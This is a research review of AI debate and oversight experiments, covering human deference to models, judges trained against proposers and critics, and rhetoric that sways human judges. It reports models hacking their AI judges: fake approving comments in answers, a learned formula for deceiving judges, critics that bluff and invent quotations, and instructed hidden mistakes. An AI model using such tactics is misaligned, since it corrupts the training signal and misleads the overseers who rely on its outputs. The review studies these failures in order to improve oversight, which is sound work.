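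A more recent experiment had a result in the same direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 GPQA questions (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). Among cases where Sonnet never changed its answer, Haiku accepted 67% of its correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every question, Haiku accepted only 6% or 9%, depending on the instructions. But the 15% is only 7 of 47 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

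On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Haiku rejected most answers of both kinds, so it wasn't just deferring to Sonnet, but it was no longer more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

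### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

People may also defer to a model while appearing to supervise it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, and people had five minutes to answer each of these.

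| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that participants may have improved on MMLU simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Participants had described ways of cross-examining the model, such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed, but these methods may not explain the improvement.

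On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain. People who knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57%, which is what participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly, without special prompting. If people took its answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. This assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others, which is probably generous.

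The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if cross-examination helped. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. They doubt that the strategy would have helped much there, since five minutes is too short to read the story. Some participants checked the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and then looking it up in the text.

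### More research, more confidence

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, on questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. In the first experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before they answered, and half of them also read a short argument for each option. The model alone was right 75% of the time, which is what people would have scored by accepting all its answers. Those who only had the chat scored 69%. Those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

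The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

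GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. After researching a question, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a false answer while investigating it.

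Participants' explanations suggest that many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation, although they often lacked the knowledge to recognise such evidence. One found a legal question too difficult to settle and leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The researchers also showed the suggestions to experts, who thought that only 39% of those for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

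Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing the answer first from the difficulty of the subject matter. The researchers also tested only simple forms of help, and they say one can learn little from their results about stronger protocols such as debates with several turns.

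They recommended open consultancy as a baseline and knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found protocols that beat it, but their judges were AI models.

### Why deference looks better as models improve

The score of a judge who accepts everything rises whenever the model improves, even though the judge still accepts every wrong answer.

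Such a judge is also useless for training the model, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Roger saw that his own scheme could produce such a judge if developers trained it alongside an open consultant that was nearly always right, because the judge could learn to trust the consultant completely. His solution was to train the judge on arguments for randomly assigned sides, so that it learns to assess the argument without giving the model credit for choosing that side. Assigned sides may therefore be useful for training a judge even if the model being supervised chooses its own.

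Most judges fall between careful checking and complete deference. In the hypothetical example below, one judge assesses 1,000 answers from each of two models. Model A is right 70% of the time and Model B is right 95% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of each model's right answers, but accepts 40% of Model A's wrong answers and 70% of Model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 of 700 | 855 of 950 |
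| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 300 | 35 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 81% | 87% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong answers caught | 60% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts if the judge accepted everything | 70% | 95% |

The judge does better with model B by most of these measures. The judge's verdicts are correct more often, and far fewer of the answers it accepts are wrong. But it catches only half as large a share of the model's mistakes. It is fair to say both that the stronger model helped this judge and that its wrong answers misled the judge more easily.

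With model A, the judge's scrutiny raises accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with accepting everything. With model B, it lowers accuracy by 8 points, because the judge rejects 95 right answers in order to catch 15 wrong ones. If accuracy were the only goal, the judge should accept all of model B's answers, including the 50 wrong ones. The judge's approval is also a weaker training signal for model B, because right answers are only 20 points more likely to be approved than wrong ones, compared with 50 points for model A.

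The figures don't show why the judge catches a smaller share of model B's mistakes. Model B may argue more convincingly for wrong answers, or it may go wrong only on questions that the judge also finds difficult. Either way, the judge accepts few wrong answers from model B only because model B is rarely wrong. If model B deliberately gave wrong answers as often as model A does, and the judge still accepted 70% of them, it would accept 210 instead of 35, compared with 120 from model A.

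## Whether debate holds up when models are trained against the judge

The studies that favour debate mostly measure the judge's accuracy, but what matters after training is the accuracy of the model's first answer, which is normally all that users see. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, points out that a model can improve even if its judge does not become more accurate, as long as right answers receive a higher reward than wrong ones on average. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measures this advantage by the judge's discrimination, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

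### Training without an opponent

Zhou trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school mathematics. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without the answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's discrimination between correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

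Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The low accuracy left a lot of room for the judge to overrate the model. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by up to 80 points when a model is right 20% of the time, but by at most 16 when it is right 84% of the time. When the models reasoned normally, the acceptance rate after training exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points.

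The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. A larger Qwen model accepted 77% of them, and a panel of three models from different developers unanimously accepted 55%. The original judge still accepted 72% when told to work out the answer for itself, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems. In a similar programming test, the same rule made a smaller judge worse because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy is therefore least useful to judges that cannot do the task themselves, which are the judges debate is meant to help.

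Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before giving a score are harder to exploit. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. They then trained other models to score well with these judges. When the judges did not reason, these models eventually earned almost perfect scores from them but falling scores from the large model. Using a bigger judge only delayed this.

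When the judges did reason, the large model also gave higher scores, which looked like real improvement. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of the most successful models, they found it had learned a formula for deceiving AI judges and used it in all 100 examples they inspected. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where this model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The reasoning judges had learned by copying the large model's reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. When the researchers left out that step, the large model was no longer fooled and gave lower scores.

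### Adding a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy and to train a third model for comparison, which was rewarded for being correct. They held out half of the problems for testing, and the judge could solve 66.7% of these on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

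The proposer's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's verdicts in its favour, with or without a critic. In debate, the critic wrote a short critique before the judge voted, and its reward was 1 − *r*. One model learned both roles, with different instructions for each. It could reason at length in private in either role, but the judge saw only the solution and the critique. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning.

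To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1. If a judge accepts everything, the formula divides by zero, and the score is usually set to 0.

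In the invented table of 100 answers near the start, the MCC before training is (40 × 30 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or 0.41. It falls to 0.14 after course X, which produced a better model with more convincing mistakes, and rises to 0.59 after course Y, which produced a worse model with more obvious ones. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, so by their definition a model can hack its judge while becoming more accurate.

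Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, although its reward kept rising. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

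Accuracy was 72.6% when training used the judge's verdicts alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when training used true answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the first and last figures (2.1 of 4.7 points). Because that difference is small, the 45% is sensitive to small errors. If accuracy with a critic had been one point lower, the share recovered would have been just under a quarter.

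### How solid the gain is

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reached a higher peak than training without a critic. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Ten attempts at each of 100 problems give less information than one attempt at each of 1,000, because all ten attempts at a hard problem tend to fail. They also pool four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, and compare them with three runs without a critic and a single run on true answers. The separate debate runs behaved similarly, which makes the pooling more reasonable.

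However, comparing peaks makes training without a critic look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find the best point in each run. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop, and might keep training until the model became much worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stable accuracy more important than the 2 extra points.

Debate's stability may come partly from slower learning. Only half of each batch trained the proposer, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. To check whether learning had levelled off, the researchers matched proposers against critics from different points in training. Neither role appeared to improve much after about 40% of the training steps, and accuracy stopped rising at about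 the same time. Slow learning alone doesn't easily explain why the proposer stopped improving without starting to hack the judge.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its answers that imitated the judge or an opponent approving its work. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

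In one late example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer counted the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain, 2^7 = 128, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may add it at any point after lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included an imaginary opponent who could find no flaw in it.

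In debate, the proposer no longer wrote this kind of commentary, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often correctly pointed out missing steps. In one case, the proposer showed that a cubic equation met a necessary condition for having three real solutions, then treated the condition as sufficient. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real solution at the value in question, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

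### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With both, the model became almost as accurate as the one trained with a critic and the normal judge. Letting the proposer answer had shown no benefit in preliminary tests with the normal judge.

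In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training, rebuttals made no measurable difference. They may matter more with a trained critic because it gives the proposer more to rebut. Against the weaker judge, the critic often bluffed, invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge when the proposer could not reply. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. The researchers see this as tentative support for longer debates, although neither side argued as they had hoped.

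The researchers also told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower, but during training it peaked at roughly the usual level, both with and without a critic. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than disguising a mistake. As before, accuracy peaked higher with debate than without a critic, and the judge stayed more reliable. When they also told the critic to mislead the weaker judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

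Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test. A model can stop following an instruction when training penalizes it for doing so, but a model with its own reasons to deceive might hide them during training. Two such models might also cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues say in a post about the work that debate training depends on starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this.

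Other ways of helping the judge were less successful. In one test, the judge saw two separate solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. Numbered steps lowered the model's peak accuracy and eventually made its hacking worse. Unlike either method, the critic addressed the proposer's own solution and had an incentive to find fault with it.

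### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate's success in this experiment depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

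Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but did not stop the critic from trying to manipulate the judge. Early in training it often agreed that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It received more reward for persuading the judge to reject correct solutions than for confirming them, so this happened even when its instructions described it as an "honest broker" who should confirm them. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes came close to dominating the debate. The post describes some of its arguments as "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge".

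The critic has an advantage because it writes second and can adapt its attack to a particular solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. This could happen more often on harder problems, where a flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

Another test suggests that honest persuasion was hard to learn. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. When rewarded for its own verdict, the critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have changed too little in response to the critic, or been too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from them. By contrast, a critic rewarded only for attacking quickly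 learned to bluff.

Hacking may also spread more easily from one problem to the next than mathematical skill does. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers improved faster on those problems but did worse on new ones. This difference was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The same trick may work on the judge every time, even though each kind of problem needs its own mathematics, so a few problems that reward the trick could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

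*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a similar assessment in its review of earlier work. It describes debate as promising for training but says that preventing models from exploiting the judge remains an open challenge.

### Whether an unfair critic matters

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic does not have to be fair. Its job is to challenge the proposer's answer as strongly as possible, like a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. Developers discard the critique after training and keep only the proposer's ability to give a first answer, so Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies if the proposer's first answers are correct more often as a result.

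This argument holds as long as criticism hurts wrong answers more than right ones. The invented figures below show four possible critics or judges, assuming half the answers are right.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average advantage of being right | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and the proposer has hacked the judge | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
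| The critic mostly finds real mistakes | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The critic attacks everything, but less successfully when the answer is right | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the judge wrongly rejects 70% of right answers, yet being right still increases the proposer's reward by four times as much as in the first row. An unfair critic can therefore be better for training than no critic. In the last row, the proposer gets no reward whatever it writes, so training does not reinforce solving the problem. This probably happened in the runs without a word limit.

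An example from Arcadia Alignment's experiments shows that a faulty argument can lead a judge to the correct verdict. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching path. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The program's formula gave 6. One critique made the same mistake, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. With another critique, which gave the answer as 4, the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The second critique had the wrong answer but was right that the program was faulty, so the training signal would have been correct.

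The argument is less convincing for how the model behaves outside debates. The proposer and critic are the same model, so discarding the critiques does not discard what the model learned by writing them. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards because rewarding small acts of misconduct might lead to a general tendency to cheat. Rewarding critiques that contain invented quotations could have the same effect. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid this but would need twice the memory. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether debate training reduces deception more broadly.

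A developer could instead stop rewarding the critic for attacking correct answers. Under the instructions Elasky and colleagues used, both sides could win when the solution was correct, and the critic lost if it disagreed with a solution that the judge accepted. But if developers trained models on these rewards, both sides might also gain by agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge was likely to accept. Elasky and colleagues did not face this problem because they did not train their models. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, but the results were no better than without a critic.

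### Why other experiments came out differently

In earlier work, Arnesen and colleagues also found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. Two other experiments from 2026 are closer to Kenton and colleagues' because they measure the proposer's accuracy.

One study, run at about the same time, used reinforcement learning on easier mathematics problems. When the judge was weak, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, though less accurate than a model trained on true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had the last word, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked at the end. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the proposer kept improving. This result resembles the third row of the invented table and is the best evidence that an unfair critic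 can still provide a useful training signal, but it comes from a single set of runs with one random seed.

Kenton and colleagues say the task partly explains why the results differed from their own. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems and recognise most mistakes, so its developers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with little room to improve at finding mistakes can still increase its reward by becoming more manipulative. The rules on length may also matter, since critiques in the other experiment could be several times longer than the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed.

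Arcadia Alignment tested debate without changing the models' weights, on 28 questions involving programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated which solution best-of-N would choose. If *N* is the number of solutions drawn at random with replacement, and a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among the 50, the probability of choosing it is

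(*k*/50)^N − ((*k* − 1)/50)^N.

The judge's favourite solution has *k* = 50. Its probability is 2% with one draw and about 18% with ten. The same method can select the most damaging critiques, so the researchers could optimise the proposer and the critic separately.

On the programming questions, optimising the proposer without a critic increased the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs. Debate did better than giving the proposer more room to think on the first two tasks, but worse on the proofs.

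Selecting the strongest critiques gave no measurable improvement. Most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, even one that did not get better at winning. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly by averaging out the judge's inconsistent scores. Choosing the harshest ones made little difference, except on programming questions with rebuttals. The sample is small and the uncertainty is wide, so these results could have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

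| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles and proofs |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
| Length of critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of debate on the proposer | Higher and more stable accuracy | Higher accuracy with the weak judge | Higher accuracy on most tasks |
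| Effect of optimising the critic | Apparently necessary | More right answers rejected | None measurable |

The studies disagree most sharply in the last row. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic, and they conclude that the two must train together. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was enough. The difference in method may explain this. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning can teach the proposer a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic may be unable to respond.

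Researchers at Arcadia Alignment suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one. In their tests, the proposer did not clearly learn to do this. Researchers could test the idea directly by using reinforcement learning to train the same proposer against a fixed critic and, separately, against one that learns, with the same word limit and judge.

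### Tasks without an answer key

All of these debate experiments used tasks with answers that researchers could check. Developers most need AI judges for tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research or writing code that is easy to maintain. On these tasks, a critic may have no decisive mistake to point to. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive but empty arguments to be harder for a judge to recognise.

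It would also be harder to know whether debate was working. They suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the more powerful judge gave high scores to answers designed to deceive it, and people discovered the deception only when they read the answers. A stronger judge would be a safer check if people also read a sample of the answers, though on the hardest tasks they may not be able to tell good answers from bad ones either.

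## Whether human judges can be swayed by rhetoric and prior belief

The judges in the training experiments were AI models, but people still supply many of the ratings that developers train on. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement matters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system, and list biased judgement among five bottlenecks. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning can put systematic errors into the training signal. Several recent experiments have tested how much prior beliefs and rhetoric sway people who judge debates.

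### People with settled views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who strongly supports masks could easily get this wrong, because a general outlook doesn't settle such a specific claim. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as a single consultant defending a randomly assigned answer. People gave their own answer before and after the arguments, and could ask questions in between.

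| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, so scepticism didn't stop people from learning from it. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is debate's lead over consultancy, and about half of that lead comes from consultancy making them less accurate. In the version of the study that also covers climate change, Rahman and colleagues report an overall lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

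People's confidence also matched the truth more closely after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancies.

The models could cite reference sources, so part of debate's benefit may have come from the evidence they passed on, as with the QuALITY stories, which were hidden from judges.

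### Unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which most people have only a vague opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. One pair is about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, and no text was hidden from the judge. The study collected 507 human judgements, and each person saw a single debate or consultancy.

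| What people did | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons. Carro and colleagues produced the two voting rows by combining the answers of people who had read debates, so these rows are not separate experiments.

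The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is significant, but it may look larger than it is because it started below chance. Each question had two options, so people who dropped their first answer and guessed at random would have reached about 50% without learning anything. With roughly 90 people in this condition, guessing could also have produced the final score of 57.6%. However, the people who went on to a group discussion had also read debates, and the two groups together were right 61.3% of the time, which is hard to attribute to luck with more than 200 people.

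A significant gain from debate and no gain from consultancy don't show that the two methods differ significantly. The final scores were 9 points apart, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy with human judges therefore still comes from Rahman and colleagues, and from Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories.

The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Some people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% beforehand. The researchers took this to suggest that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

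Another weakness is that no experts in these subjects checked the statements. At least one of the general beliefs counted as true is debatable, namely that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A judge who rejected it after a good debate would have been counted as misled.

### How often a single model wins people over

Consultancy directly measures how well a model persuades people, because no opponent argues the other side. Rahman and colleagues divided their consultancies by whether GPT-4o was defending the truth and whether the judge already agreed with its position.

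| GPT-4o's position | Judge's first answer | Judges who finally sided with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same | 90% |
| Correct | The opposite | 75% |
| Wrong | The same | 81% |
| Wrong | The opposite | 51% |

GPT-4o talked people out of a correct answer about half the time. Combining the rows, people sided with it in 84% of the consultancies in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong, a difference of about 21 percentage points. Sceptics sided with the wrong consultants 53% of the time, compared with 71% for people with mainstream views. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a chatbot that quotes those sources, though the experiment can't confirm this.

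In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 48.8% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 was the consultant. If a consultant defends the right answer half the time, the share of judges who believe it when it is right, minus the share who believe it when it is wrong, equals twice the judges' accuracy minus one, which here is about −2 points. This newer and much more capable model was therefore not measurably more persuasive to these judges when it was right than when it was wrong.

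The two experiments differ in too many ways besides model strength to show that the truth advantage shrinks as models improve. Most people had heard a great deal about COVID-19 and could check a consultant's claims against what they remembered, but they knew little about mirror-image molecules, and GPT-4o had sources to cite. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger and more capable Claude models are more persuasive, but this doesn't show whether the added persuasiveness helps a model more when it is right or when it is wrong. An experiment could test this by giving the same people consultants of different strengths on the same questions and recording how often they believed each one when it was right and when it was wrong.

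### Rhetoric that either side can use

A debater may win through style even when the judge has no prior opinion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story and were told not to invent facts. Participants read only the debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

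The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways and left the other side's alone:

- *Anchoring* organised the argument around facts from the opening speeches, because people tend to judge later information by what they heard first.
- *Fallacies* added faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- *Jargon* replaced plain words with legal or forensic ones.
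- *Verbosity* made the same case at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.

Half of the manipulated debates favoured the culprit's accuser and half favoured the innocent suspect's accuser, so the effect of style can be separated from the effect of being right.

Across 369 participants, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (p = 0.002, 95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and the other three ranged from 7.1 to 9.2. None of the four was significant on its own, because only about 75 people saw each one. The estimate for verbosity fits the training experiments, where critics without a word limit won by writing more.

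The effect of such rhetoric in general is probably smaller than 8.6 points. The team showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. People therefore saw only rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Training a model also keeps whatever sways the judge, so the experiment resembles judge hacking more than it resembles ordinary writing.

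Few participants noticed the manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported some biased arguing, compared with 49% in debates without manipulation. Only 30% identified the manipulated side. Those who did sided with it less often than other participants (48% compared with 63%) but were no more accurate. Resisting a manipulated argument improves accuracy only when the argument is for the wrong answer. People who said they were familiar with the bias in question followed it as often as everyone else.

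### When a bias favours falsehood

If a judge's bias can help either side, the debater with the correct answer can use rhetoric to exploit it too. The effect on accuracy then depends on who does so and how much each side gains.

In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a rhetorical manipulation multiplies the odds of a verdict for the side that uses it by about 1.44. That equals about 64 points on the rating scale that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. The table applies the 1.44 multiplier to an imaginary judge who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) when neither side uses the manipulation.

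| Who uses the rhetoric | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| Only the side with the correct answer | 85% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 74% |
| One side, chosen at random | 79% |
| Both sides | 80% |

When both sides use rhetoric, its effects cancel. When only one side, chosen at random, uses it, some verdicts follow the rhetoric rather than the substance of the arguments, which adds noise to the training signal but lowers accuracy by only about 1 point. The damage becomes serious when rhetoric helps wrong answers more than right ones. If it multiplied a wrong answer's odds by 1.44 squared, or about 2.1, and a right answer's by only 1.44, accuracy would be 74% even with both sides using it.

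Experimenters should therefore measure how much a rhetorical style changes the truth advantage. They would record how much arguing for the correct answer in that style raises the share of people who side with it, do the same for the wrong answer, and subtract the second gain from the first. The style helps the truth if the result is positive and falsehood if it is negative.

Liu and colleagues do not report whether manipulation helped one side more than the other, because their model assumes the same effect on both. In the 297 manipulated debates, 174 people sided with the manipulated argument and 153 named the real culprit. If the manipulated argument accused the real culprit in half of these debates, the totals imply that about 89 people followed it when it was right (60%) and 85 when it was wrong (57%). In unmanipulated debates, 51% chose the culprit and 49% the innocent suspect, so by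 this estimate each side gained 8 or 9 points when its argument was manipulated.

An even-handed bias would produce this result. But only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible. The judges were also right only about 51% of the time, with or without manipulation. Judges who are already close to guessing have little accuracy to lose, so the experiment would need easier cases to show whether rhetoric makes judges who are usually right less accurate.

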